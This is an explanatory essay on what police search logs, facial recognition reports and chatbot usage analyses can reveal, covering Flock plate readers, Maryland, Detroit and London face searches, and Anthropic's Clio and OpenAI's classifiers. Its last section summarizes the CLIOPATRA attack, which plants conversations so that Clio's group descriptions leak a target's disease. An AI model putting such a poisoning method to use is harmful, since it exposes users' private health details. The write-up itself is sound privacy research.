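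We can't estimate total misuse from the known cases. A police officer in Niceville, Florida, fired over 192 improper searches, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" in his department misused the system. His chief said an audit had found only one offender. Officers who misuse the system have a strong incentive to enter an ordinary reason, so the recorded reasons alone can't show whether the officer or the chief is right.

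### Tidier entries from a menu

Flock's drop-down menu of offenses standardizes spelling and abbreviations, so "inv," "invest" and "investigation" no longer appear as three different reasons, and it keeps blanks and gibberish out of the required field. But the menu records only what an officer selects, and an officer using the system to stalk an ex could select a false reason. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* criticizes the menu for giving police a list of acceptable purposes to choose from, "whether it was accurate or not."

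Suppose we somehow knew the true purposes of 1,000 searches and could compare them with what officers entered under each system.

| Purpose | True number | Typed reasons | Menu choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cars | 400 | 250 | 450 |
| Drugs | 350 | 200 | 380 |
| Assault | 240 | 150 | 170 |
| Personal | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| No usable reason | 0 | 400 | 0 |

When officers type their reasons, an analyst knows that 400 purposes are missing and can allow for them. When officers choose from a menu, every search has an offense recorded, but at least 80 are wrong because some officers in a hurry clicked on whatever was handy. The menu log looks better, but an analyst can't tell from it how large its errors are.

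The menu's "Other" option keeps some of the uncertainty visible, but if enough officers choose it, the log may not show what the searches were mostly for. Suppose theft accounts for 35 percent of searches, drugs for 25 percent and "Other" for 30 percent. If half of the "Other" searches were really about drugs, drugs would be the main use, at 40 percent. Reclassifying "Other" searches could reverse the order of the top two purposes whenever "Other" is larger than the gap between them.

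TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches with answers like "LMAO"* (2026) reports that many officers select "other" as the reason for a search. But "other" was rare in Signal Cleveland's analysis of the city's network log, perhaps partly because officers who pick it have to type an explanation. That requirement also makes it quicker to pick a specific but wrong offense.

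The menu's categories can also be too broad to show whether a search was related to crime. Have I Been Flocked noticed "City Planning/Traffic Analysis" among the options in a screenshot that Flock published. Carscoops reports that Axon, a competitor, asks for both an offense category and a written reason in its current software. This design is better because a reader can compare the two, though an officer can still write "investigation."

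### What Flock's August 2026 changes can catch

About a week after the Post's investigation, Flock said it would require a case number for every search, review all searches automatically and cut the default storage time for plate scans from 30 days to seven, according to The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*. Agencies could already turn on the case number requirement and the automatic review, but only about a third had turned on the review.

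A case number can reveal that a search had no case behind it, but only if somebody checks it against the department's files. An officer can also copy a number from an unrelated case. The ACLU cites civil rights lawyers who report that police sometimes enter wrong case numbers for body camera footage they want to hide. The numbers are of little use to outsiders, who can't look up the cases. For the department or an auditor, though, they are the most useful of the changes. They make it possible to count investigations instead of searches, as Woodburn's police did, and to take the offense from the case file instead of the officer's hurried entry.

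The automatic review looks for suspicious behavior, such as repeated searches of one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night, so it can catch an officer whose stated reasons are all plausible. In Shively, Kentucky, an automated audit led to the arrest of an officer over searches for the mother of his child, according to Katko's *Shively police officer arrested after Flock audit uncovers thousands of unauthorized searches*. KQ2 gives the number as 2,048 searches from January into May, or at least 13 a day, which a tool should catch. An officer who looks up an ex once a week would be much harder to detect. Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, points out that nobody has independently evaluated the tool. Flock won't disclose its criteria, arguing that disclosure would help people avoid detection.

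The review will also flag legitimate work, probably including cases like the Norfolk hunt, in which one plate was searched 900 times. Suppose 140 of Flock's 140,000 users are stalking somebody, and the tool flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 126 stalkers and about 1,400 innocent officers, so only one flag in 12 would be right. The workload would still be manageable, at less than one flag for every four agencies. A bigger problem is that the person reviewing the flags may be the one misusing the system. In some towns the police chief administers the Flock account, and the officers accused of misuse include chiefs.

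Storing scans for less time limits what a search can reveal, but it doesn't catch anyone. Most of the Norfolk searches looked back 30 days and would now return only a week of history. The change would hardly affect a stalker who searches every day. Agencies can also override the default and keep scans for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves.

Flock said it would also let agencies limit camera sharing to certain kinds of investigation, for instance allowing it for violent crime but not immigration enforcement. These limits depend on officers entering the true purpose of a search. The ACLU reports that officers got past an earlier filter for forbidden searches by typing "investigation" or "hehehe."

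### What the logs can still establish

The most believable entries are those that could get the officer into trouble. Range Media found that deputies in Spokane County, Washington, typed "TRAFFIC" and "traffic infraction" as reasons, although the sheriff's office prohibits using its cameras for traffic enforcement. Few officers would invent a reason like that. A count of searches labeled "ICE" or "protest" is therefore a lower bound on the true number, once analysts have removed duplicates and misleading entries, such as the "Employment Background" entry that EFF found.

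A count of searches labeled with a respectable purpose, such as "missing child" or "welfare check," isn't a lower bound on the true number, because some of those searches may have had nothing to do with that purpose. An advocate who uses the logs to show how often police search for missing children therefore needs to check the case files even more than a critic who counts immigration searches does.

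Analysts can also ignore the recorded reasons and look for patterns in the searches. If a log includes plate numbers, a plate that one officer has searched 400 times stands out whatever the reason field contains. Have I Been Flocked's *Agency Redactions* points out that analysts can't tell one "investigation" from another without those numbers. Repetition alone doesn't prove misuse, and it also matters who searched and when. In Norfolk, multiple officers searched for one car after an assault on a colleague, whereas the Georgia chief searched for one woman's car over about 13 months, often between midnight and 4 a.m. Outsiders can't make this comparison with the newer network logs, which leave out names and plates, but a department still can with the log of its own searches.

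The best way to measure what police use the system for is to draw a random sample of searches and read the case file behind each one. If an auditor checks 200 searches and finds that 30 were logged under the wrong offense or had no case, the error rate is about 15 percent, give or take five points. The auditor can then use the files to correct the shares for each purpose, which sorting keywords cannot do.

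A random sample is much less useful for finding rare abuses. If none of 300 sampled searches was personal, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent, or 2,300 of the 230,000 searches in Norfolk's log. An auditor who wants to find stalkers should start with the plates that a single officer has searched most often.

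## Facial recognition: search counts and mandatory reports

Supporters of police facial recognition, like those of license plate readers, often argue from the gravest crimes. As Maryland prepared to regulate the technology, the Security Industry Association, a trade group, called it "an indispensable tool in fighting child sexual exploitation and human trafficking" in *Maryland Set to Enact Nation’s Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of …* (2024). Police in Montgomery County, Maryland, have a free tool for this work, Spotlight, which compares photos of possible trafficking victims with online sex ads. In 2025 they ran no searches with Spotlight and 71 with two other systems, mostly in robbery, homicide and assault cases.

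The trade group could still be right despite the zero, because specialists elsewhere may rely on such tools, and a county without a suitable photo has no reason to run a search. But anyone who judged the county's use of facial recognition by the trafficking argument would have got it wrong. In *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*, a study for the research organization RAND, Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023) concluded that nobody had yet measured the technology's benefits and weighed them against its risks. The first concern they list is whether police will use it for minor crimes, which can be checked by counting searches.

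### Early records

Researchers at Georgetown University's law school reported in 2016 that police were running about 8,000 searches a month on a single system in Florida. That figure shows how routine the technology had become, but not what the searches were for. In 2019 the researchers released records of searches of driver's license photos, some of which concerned minor crimes. The records don't show how common such searches were.

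Logs from Long Beach, California, do include reasons. *'This Doesn't Look Good'*, by the local news outlet FORTHE, reports that the city's police ran over 4,000 searches of Los Angeles County's mugshot database between 2009 and 2020. At least 1,016 of them, roughly a quarter, had neither a case number nor a suspected crime. Officers left 141 entries blank and wrote only "Suspect ID" in another 161, which a police spokesperson couldn't explain.

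Most of the rest came from one episode between June and November 2020, when officers ran 711 searches with the reason "PDPROTEST" or something close to it. The police said they were looking for people who had looted shops on May 31, during a protest over the killing of George Floyd, and that the suspects in the security footage had no case numbers of their own. The task force obtained 78 arrest warrants and sent prosecutors another 79 cases, so there was clearly a real investigation. But an officer could have used the same label to identify someone who had only marched, and nobody could tell from the log which kind of search it was. County staff were supposed to check that each request had a case number, but they approved these without one.

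The department defended the technology by citing a January 2020 case in which a face search helped detectives find a man who had robbed and badly hurt an elderly couple. He received a 20-year sentence. Nobody has published a similar account of the results of the other 4,000 searches.

### What Maryland makes police publish

FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Criminal Procedure § 2-510* (2025) requires every police agency that uses facial recognition to publish a report by February 1 for the previous calendar year, so the public can learn the basic numbers without requesting the logs. The agency must name each system and the databases it searched, and give the number of searches on each system and the type of crime behind each use. It must also report how many possible matches led to further investigation, with the age, race and gender of the people matched if the government's records include them.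 The agency must disclose data breaches and unauthorized uses as well.

Agencies send these reports to a state office by May 1. That office passes each agency's figures to the governor and the legislature by October 1.

The table compares data from two Montgomery County reports with two years of figures from Detroit, whose police report their searches to a civilian board. The county's figures come from the Montgomery County Police Department's *MCPD 2025 Facial Recognition Annual Data Report* and its earlier *Facial Recognition Annual Data (FRAD) Report*. Detroit's come from the local news outlet BridgeDetroit and the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026), which has data through December 28, 2025.

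| | Montgomery, 2025 | Montgomery, earlier | Detroit, 2020 | Detroit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 29 (41%) | 14 | 37 (32%) | 3 |
| Homicide | 17 (24%) | 9 | 3 (3%) | 3 |
| Assault | 14 (20%) | 6 | 67 (58%) | 3 |
| Other crimes | 11 (15%) | 6 | 8 (7%) | 0 |
| All searches | 71 | 35 | 115 | 9 |
| Match or lead | 26 (37%) | 6 or 7 | About 69 (60%) | 1 (11%) |

Montgomery County's "other" searches in 2025 were five for weapons offenses, four for rape and two for drugs. This is good evidence that the department used facial recognition for serious crimes, as supporters say, though not for the crimes the trade group named. Maryland law limits these searches to a list of mostly serious offenses, so the mix partly reflects the law rather than detectives' preferences.

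The law requires separate search counts for each system, so a photo that detectives run through both counts as two searches. In 2025 they ran 41 searches on a state system that includes driver's license photos and 30 on a regional system that holds only mugshots. For every type of crime, they ran no more searches on the regional system than on the state system, as we would expect if they often tried the same photo on both. If they also ran every photo from the regional searches through the state system, the 71 searches covered only 41 photos, and at least 20 of those, or 49 percent, produced a lead, compared with 37 percent based on the report's own totals.

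The earlier return shows that a legal duty to publish doesn't guarantee correct numbers. The Montgomery County Police Department gave a total of 34 searches, but its rows add up to 35, and it reported five matches from the state system but listed six people. A more important problem is that it didn't state the period covered. The county's monthly rate of searches doubled in 2025 if the return covers all of 2024, but fell by half if it covers only the last three months of 2024, after the law took effect.

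Montgomery County's 2025 report gives the race of eight of the 26 people matched. It lists the race of the other 18 as "unknown," which the law permits when the records searched don't include race. Legislators asked for race so that the public could check for unequal treatment, but eight people are too few to show this.

The annual reports don't show whether detectives found other evidence after a search produced a lead, whether they made an arrest, or whether the match was wrong. Detectives need other evidence because prosecutors generally can't introduce a face search result in court, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024). An agency's audits might contain some of this information, but FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Criminal Procedure § 2-505* (2025) allows audit materials to be destroyed and otherwise provides for their disclosure to prosecutors,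 the public defender and the attorney general.

### Detroit's rules and its nine searches

Detroit's police bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. During that time, a face search over a theft from a Shinola store pointed to Robert Williams, an innocent man whom police later arrested. In 2019 the Board of Police Commissioners restricted searches to violent crimes and home invasions. It also banned facial recognition on live video and at protests, and required weekly reports.

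Nearly all the searches since then have fit those limits. In 2020 a few requests fell outside the three main crimes, for reasons such as arson, kidnapping and home invasion. At least one concerned damage to property, which is hard to place under either permitted heading, though it may have been part of a violent incident. In 2025 the Detroit Police Department counted three searches each for murder, robbery and aggravated assault, and no violations of policy. (BridgeDetroit gives two robberies, but its figures then add up to eight.)

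The rule probably helped produce this distribution. The Williams search concerned a theft, which the 2019 policy would have ruled out. But that is only one search, and without a breakdown by crime for 2017 and 2018, we can't tell whether police used to run many searches over thefts or hardly any. Officers also know which crimes the policy allows when they fill in the request, so they could misstate the crime, although a murder or robbery is harder to invent than "suspicious activity" because there should be a victim and a case file.

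The limit on crimes did not make searches rare. Detroit police ran 136 in 2021, their highest annual total, while the limit was in force. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that the number was still 100 in 2023, then fell to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025.

The department attributes the fall to changes it made in August 2024, after settling a lawsuit by Williams. Under these changes, police can't arrest somebody on a face match alone, or put a person in a lineup without independent evidence connecting that person to the crime. The explanation is plausible, because detectives will run a search less often if it creates more work and proves less.

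The new rules can't fully explain the decline, because it began before them. At the 2023 rate, police would have run about 58 searches by the end of July 2024, before the new rules, but they ran 28 in the entire year. One possible cause of the earlier decline is the case of Porcha Woodruff, who sued after police wrongly arrested her in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant.

Leads have become rarer too. About 60 percent of requests in 2020 produced a possible match, while only one of nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. If the chance of success were still 60 percent, a result that poor would happen less than once in 200 times, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Detectives may now use the technology only when nothing else has worked, and the pictures in those cases are probably worse. Analysts may also have become stricter about what they call a lead, which would be an improvement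 even though it makes the technology look less useful.

A lead can be wrong, as it was when a search led police to Woodruff. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or a conviction. The ACLU knows of at least 14 wrongful arrests nationwide that followed mistaken face matches, but that number covers only known cases and doesn't give an error rate. The Williams settlement required an audit of every case since 2017 in which Detroit police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. In spring 2026 the department said the audit was complete but couldn't immediately provide a summary. The findings would be far more useful for assessing errors than the weekly counts are.

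All nine photos that police searched in 2025 were of Black men, and all but four of the people in the 2020 requests were Black. Detroit is more than three-quarters Black, so nine out of nine could be chance, but 111 out of 115 is well above that share. The suspects in the crimes under investigation would be a better comparison than the city's residents. But if the software makes more mistakes with darker skin, Black residents bear nearly all of that risk, whatever the reason for the imbalance.

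People can judge the low total in opposite ways. A member of the police board called it "a good thing," because facial recognition should be a last resort, while an ACLU lawyer said the number should be zero. In an earlier year, when searches equaled about 1 percent of the city's violent crimes, an academic who works with the police thought this looked "pretty judicious," according to BridgeDetroit's *What we know so far about Detroit’s controversial use of facial recognition*. None of them could tell from the count whether crimes had gone unsolved because detectives searched less. The right number isn't obvious, since Montgomery County ran about eight times as many searches as Detroit in 2025 for much the same crimes.

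Detroit no longer pays for its own facial recognition software. It sends requests to the Michigan State Police, which also lets other agencies search its mugshots directly. Detroit says it includes its requests in its reports to the board. The State Police's own count of those requests would be an independent check, but the agency set a price of $1,000 when BridgeDetroit asked for it.

### What the New Orleans reports missed

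A city can publish accurate reports about one facial recognition system while its police use another. In 2022, New Orleans again allowed its police to request face searches, mainly for violent crimes, and required them to report the results to the city council. Thompson (2024) reports in *One Year of New Orleans Police Department Facial Recognition Data* that the searches had produced little after about a year, relying on Politico's analysis of the department's figures.

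In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that New Orleans officers had also been receiving live alerts from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit. Its cameras compared the face of everyone who walked past with a watchlist and notified officers of a match. The police left these cases out of the reports that the council had required, so council members who read them would have concluded that facial recognition was rarely used in the city and seldom worked.

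A count of searches leaves out live face alerts because, like hot list alerts from plate readers, they aren't searches. A private group's scans don't appear in a police department's log either. The missing cases differ in kind from the reported ones, so multiplying the official figures by a correction factor would not have accounted for them.

### Live facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition compares everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist of known people, whereas detectives in Maryland and Detroit start with a picture of an unknown suspect. If the software scores a face as similar enough to one on the list, it alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Final Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2024) forbids this use, but London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) used live facial recognition on 231 occasions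 in 2025, up from 23 in 2023.

According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), officers scanned more than 3 million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and made 962 arrests. Over a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Ten alerts were false, and none led to an arrest. Officers didn't stop four of the people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The force says that without the technology, wanted people might have stayed at large or taken much more police time to find.

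The Met puts its false alert rate at 0.0003 percent, which is ten false alerts divided by more than 3 million faces scanned. As with Flock's billions of plate scans, the number of scans is the wrong denominator for judging how far officers should trust an alert. We need the share of alerts that were wrong. If each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, and at most about 1 percent were false. That upper limit is more than 3,000 times the published rate, though still impressively low. These figures also cover only one year. In February 2024, officers held an anti-knife campaigner for 30 minutes outside London Bridge station after a false match.

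Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Even if 40 percent of the people passing the cameras were Black, about three times their share of London's population, false alerts that fell on passersby at random would be for Black people in eight or more of ten cases only about 1 percent of the time. The Met's reply therefore depends on which group it used for comparison.

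The main dispute is over what the arrests were for. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026) reads the same annual report as evidence that police mostly use the cameras against theft. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the cameras, notes that theft and related offenses were the most common reason for arrest, followed by breaches of court orders and bail. In 2023 the mayor had defended the technology partly as a way to find suspected terrorists and vulnerable people, but the report lists no arrests for terrorism, and Met officers told Garbett that their watchlists include no missing people.

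Both descriptions of the arrests can be accurate. The most common group of offenses can make up less than half of the total, and Garbett's theft group includes burglary, which many victims would call serious. The Met's category overlaps with other offense types, so a stalker who breaches a court order could be counted under both breaches and violence against women. The force's figures also seem to depend on how it defines the category. The Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using Live Facial Recognition* reported just over 100 arrests for *serious* violence against women and girls among more than 1,000 arrests, or about a tenth. The annual report's figure of "over a quarter" omits the word "serious." The two counts cover different periods, but a looser definition is more likely to explain most of the gap.

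The police also describe the total in flattering terms. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* quotes the Met's lead for the technology as saying that it has taken "more than 1,700 dangerous offenders" off the streets since the start of 2024. The Metropolitan Police earlier reported 540 arrests for offenses "ranging from shoplifting to rape," and Garbett counts 1,130 in 2025. Those add up to 1,670, so the "dangerous offenders" appear to be everyone police arrested, including shoplifters.

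A breakdown of the watchlist by the reason each person is on it would show what police were using the cameras for better than even a perfect table of arrests by offense. Arrests depend on who is on the watchlist and who happens to walk by, so the table would not be a full usage distribution. A van outside a shopping center, for example, may scan more thieves than murderers. The watchlists contain people wanted by the courts, suspects and people under court orders, and they have grown with nearly every deployment. At one deployment in July 2024, the list held nearly 50 faces for every person who passed the camera.

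The court orders explain why a correct alert often leads to no further action. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. Over the whole year, Garbett counts 925 people whom police stopped without taking further action, nearly as many as they arrested. An alert isn't a mistake just because the person isn't wanted for arrest, though Big Brother Watch (2025) objects, accurately, that most people the system flagged weren't. One man who wasn't wanted for arrest was on the watchlist because of an order restricting his internet use. Officers checked his phone and found an app that hid his browsing, and he received a 20-month sentence.

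The number of arrests for each face scanned varies widely from place to place.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | About 3,100 |
| Westminster, 2025 | Over 1 million | 147 | About 6,800 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| London rail police trial | Over 500,000 | 0 | None |

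*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rail trial cost £320,000 and produced one match, which was false. At the Met's overall arrest rate, half a million faces would have led to about 160 arrests. The difference may come from the watchlists rather than the cameras.

Croydon was the first place in London where the Met mounted these cameras on street fixtures such as lampposts instead of vans. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that one of the 173 arrests there led to a two-year sentence for a registered sex offender. Police also arrested a man wanted for rape, and a woman who had failed to appear in court over an assault more than 20 years earlier. The woman's case is unusually good evidence that the cameras found somebody ordinary policing had missed, though it does little to show that finding her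 was worth much, because Garbett calculates that she was probably 15 at the time of the assault.

The force credits the pilot with a 10.5 percent fall in crime compared with the same months a year earlier, according to the IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial*. The comparison has no control area, which is also a weakness of the before-and-after figures for plate readers. The Met had also already been sending facial recognition vans to Croydon in the earlier period, so those months weren't free of the technology.

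Nobody can yet work out whether the arrests justify the expense. The Met says it doesn't collect specific costs for live facial recognition, because officers use it to support wider operations, and it has refused to say how many officers take part. That number matters because five arrests in a day may be good value if a van needs six officers, but not if it needs forty.

The Met's figures also leave out scans by cameras that other bodies run. In September 2025, Hammersmith and Fulham council said it was adding live facial recognition to 20 of its own cameras. The council's operators check each match before police act.

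London's police plan to put fixed facial recognition cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, and in November they began a six-month trial of handheld devices that let officers check a person's face on the spot. Big Brother Watch (2026) says 100 officers are taking part and objects that they can scan people without consent. The Metropolitan Police says officers may use the device to identify somebody for a law enforcement purpose, or to assess whether a person in custody poses a risk. Officers choose each person they scan with the device, so a count of faces and arrests would omit the officer's reason for choosing that person, which is the most important fact about each use.

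## How AI companies analyze conversations without reading them

A chatbot conversation is much better evidence of its purpose than an entry in a police search log, because it contains everything the user typed. That also makes it far more private, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and business plans.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, gives several reasons not to pay employees to read a sample of conversations: it would intrude on users, expose reviewers to distressing material and cover only a small fraction of the millions of messages people send each day. Outsiders can study public collections such as WildChat, which holds a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models. But Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that public collections lean toward casual use.

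To analyze usage, companies have a language model rather than people read the conversations. Some let software group similar conversations and name the groups afterward. Others write a list of categories beforehand and have a model sort each message into one.

### Clio, step by step

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, groups similar conversations before naming the groups. Suppose Rosa Lind, who owns a bakery in a small town, asks Claude to write to her landlord, Mr. Hale. She wants him to delay a rent increase because she is paying for lupus treatment. After three drafts, she asks what to charge for a wedding cake.

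Clio starts with a random sample. For its main results, Anthropic drew a million conversations from one week in October 2024, each with the same chance of selection. For some other analyses, it sampled Claude's replies and then kept one per conversation, which favors conversations with more replies. Rosa's conversation, which has four replies, would be about four times as likely to be included as a single question and answer.

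Clio then extracts attributes, which Anthropic calls facets, from each conversation. A simple program counts the turns, and a small language model identifies the language and answers questions such as what the user wants. The model answers open questions with a summary of at most two sentences, and Anthropic instructs it to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Rosa's summary might read, "The user asked for a letter requesting that a landlord delay a rent increase because of medical costs," which omits the wedding cake as well as Mr. Hale's name and the town.

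To group the summaries, another model converts each one into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together. Rosa's summary ends up near summaries of other letters to landlords, even if they use different words. An algorithm called k-means then places *k* centers among the summaries, assigns each summary to its nearest center and moves each center to the middle of its summaries, repeating the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The number of groups, *k*, can be in the thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because spammers could use it to work out how much they can send without forming a group of their own.

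A larger model reads 50 random summaries from inside each group and 50 from just outside it, then names the group. Rosa's group might be named "Write letters to landlords about rent and repairs." Thousands of groups are too many to browse, so Claude also proposes broader categories, merges duplicates and assigns each group to the category that fits best. The landlord letters might go under "Help with housing problems," and that category under "Assist with personal paperwork." A thousand groups could shrink to a hundred categories and then to ten.

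Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, so one tenant who writes 500 letters can't produce a published group alone. A model then rates how private each group's description is, from 1 (it could identify a person) to 5 (it identifies nobody), and Clio removes groups that score 1 or 2. An analyst sees the names, descriptions and sizes of the remaining groups, along with breakdowns by attributes such as language. Anthropic estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, which a large company can afford.

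Anthropic also uses Clio to look for abuse, without the minimum group size or the final privacy check. Authorized staff can trace those results to accounts and read flagged conversations. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that employees get no access to raw conversations, but that promise can apply only to research.

### How accurate the groups are

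People did have to read some conversations to test Clio. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. Safety software had flagged half of those conversations. The other half were chosen at random, and reviewers judged 93 percent of their summaries accurate. The summaries failed mainly on long conversations with several topics, like Rosa's. Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments to groups and found that on average about 3 percent of a group's conversations didn't clearly belong there.

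To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94 percent of them under the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84 percent.

Both tests were easier than the real task because the researchers gave Clio the list of topics and Claude had written each conversation to fit one of them. When Clio devised its own categories, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues."

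Even 94 percent accuracy can badly distort the share of a rare use. Suppose the errors spread evenly over the 19 wrong topics. A topic with a true share of *p* then has a measured share of

0.94*p* + (0.06 / 19)(1 − *p*)

A topic that accounts for 10 percent of conversations would show up as 9.7 percent, which is close. One that accounts for 0.1 percent would show up as 0.4 percent, four times its true share, because the few conversations misclassified from each common topic would together outnumber those that belong there. A usage analysis can therefore be right about what people mostly do with a chatbot but badly wrong about how often they use it for rare purposes such as research mathematics.

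Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and, in 2026, let three outside research groups design studies with it. Each group wrote a set of questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The tool tallies answers to multiple-choice questions and clusters answers to open-ended ones. Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster description before releasing it, and altered or removed less than 5 percent of them in each study.

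Anthropic has become more cautious about what the sizes of open groups mean. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), two runs on the same data will produce different groups, and one topic can be split across several of them. About 10 percent of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic, but each conversation goes into only one group. Anthropic now recommends fixed categories for measuring how common a use is, and open groups for understanding what each category contains.

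The results also depend on how researchers word their questions. If they ask Claude what went wrong in every conversation, it will find something wrong in each one. Anthropic's instructions for naming groups favor names that clearly describe harm, so ordinary legal help can be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice." A critic who adds up the groups with alarming names will overstate how often Claude causes harm. The accuracy figures from 2024 don't show whether judgments about Claude's behavior or users' feelings are reliable, because they cover only the topics of conversations.

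These mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all the results of one question from a University of Oxford study because it strongly suspected that the wording had made the tool's results misleading.

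### OpenAI's fixed categories

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, September 2025), by OpenAI and academic economists, is the best-known study that sorts messages into fixed categories. It covers about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the research summaries at Empirical Economics of AI.

An internal OpenAI tool first removes personal details from the messages. Five classifiers, each a language model with a fixed list of labels, then sort the messages. One labels each message as work or non-work, and another assigns a topic, such as "Writing" or "Practical Guidance." The most detailed classifier uses 333 labels based on O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities they involve.

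The classifiers also see up to ten earlier messages, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Rosa's second request may be just "make it firmer," which is impossible to classify without that context. Her letter would probably count as writing and her question about the cake as practical guidance. Classifying individual messages therefore keeps a second topic that a summary of the whole conversation can lose, as long as the sample includes a message about that topic.

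No person read the ChatGPT messages, so the researchers validated their classifiers on WildChat. Validation usually involves having people label the same messages as the classifier and measuring how often they agree with it. But a raw percentage of agreement can make a poor classifier look good. About 73 percent of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, so a classifier that always answered "not work" would be right about that often.

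Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate we would expect by chance. If a person and a classifier each label 73 percent of messages "not work," they will agree by chance about 61 percent of the time. Agreement of 90 percent then gives a kappa of about 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

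A high kappa on WildChat would not guarantee the same accuracy on ChatGPT. The outside researchers ran into the same problem when they moved their questions from WildChat to Claude. Some messages also have no clearly right label. Rosa's letter covers both her business rent and her medical bills, so two careful people could disagree about whether it counts as work.

To find out who uses ChatGPT for what, the researchers also needed to know users' jobs and education. They matched these data with usage in a clean room, a secure environment that allows only approved queries. The clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A researcher could learn how much managers as a group use ChatGPT for work, but couldn't look up an individual user.

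### What each method misses

Open grouping can reveal uses that nobody thought to ask about. Clio once found a large group of conversations from many accounts, all requesting search engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked harmless alone, but the accounts were working together to produce spam. Under a fixed list of categories, these requests would probably have been classified as marketing.

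Fixed categories are better for following a trend because their definitions stay the same from month to month. But a new kind of use can be hidden in "other" or a neighboring category, and whoever writes the list can influence which use comes first. Suppose writing is the main use, at 30 percent of conversations, followed by coding at 25 percent and several smaller categories. If the company splits writing into letters, at 16 percent, and essays, at 14 percent, coding becomes the main use although nobody has changed what they do. With open grouping, the ranking likewise depends on how broad the model makes each category.

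Both methods are poor at finding rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't pick out a single case of extreme misuse. It also couldn't pick out a single extraordinary success, such as the proof of a famous theorem, because the conversation would either fall below the minimum group size or be grouped with others about mathematics.

### When filtering fails

Clio and OpenAI's method both protect privacy by removing personal details and publishing results only for groups above a certain size. To test these filters in Clio, Anthropic had a model look for private information in 5,000 conversations at each stage. It found some in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The model had correctly classified 98 percent of 1,237 test examples. This is good evidence that Clio seldom leaks private details by accident,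 but nobody in the test was trying to extract them.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on Clio that tries to extract private information about a user. The researchers built a local copy of Clio and ran it on a thousand WildChat conversations plus invented medical ones. Their attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's disease. The attacker planted conversations that were likely to be grouped with the target's and to make the group's description repeat private details.

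When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker identified the right disease for 39 percent of targets, compared with 22 percent for a guess based on the known facts alone. A more cautious version of the attack answered for only 17 percent of targets but was right about all of them. When the copy ran on Qwen, a family of open models, the cautious attack answered for 65 percent of targets and was nearly always right.

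The filters failed together. About half of Claude's summaries still mentioned the disease. Across four families of models, the cautious attack extracted a disease from 163 group descriptions, and the final privacy check approved all of them. The check gave more than half of them the top score, often because they contained no names. A description that mentions a 41-year-old woman with lupus wouldn't identify Rosa to a stranger, but someone who already knows her could learn about her illness from it.

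Anthropic's case for Clio's privacy relies on several layers of filtering. Four filters that each miss a tenth of private details would let through only one detail in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same details.

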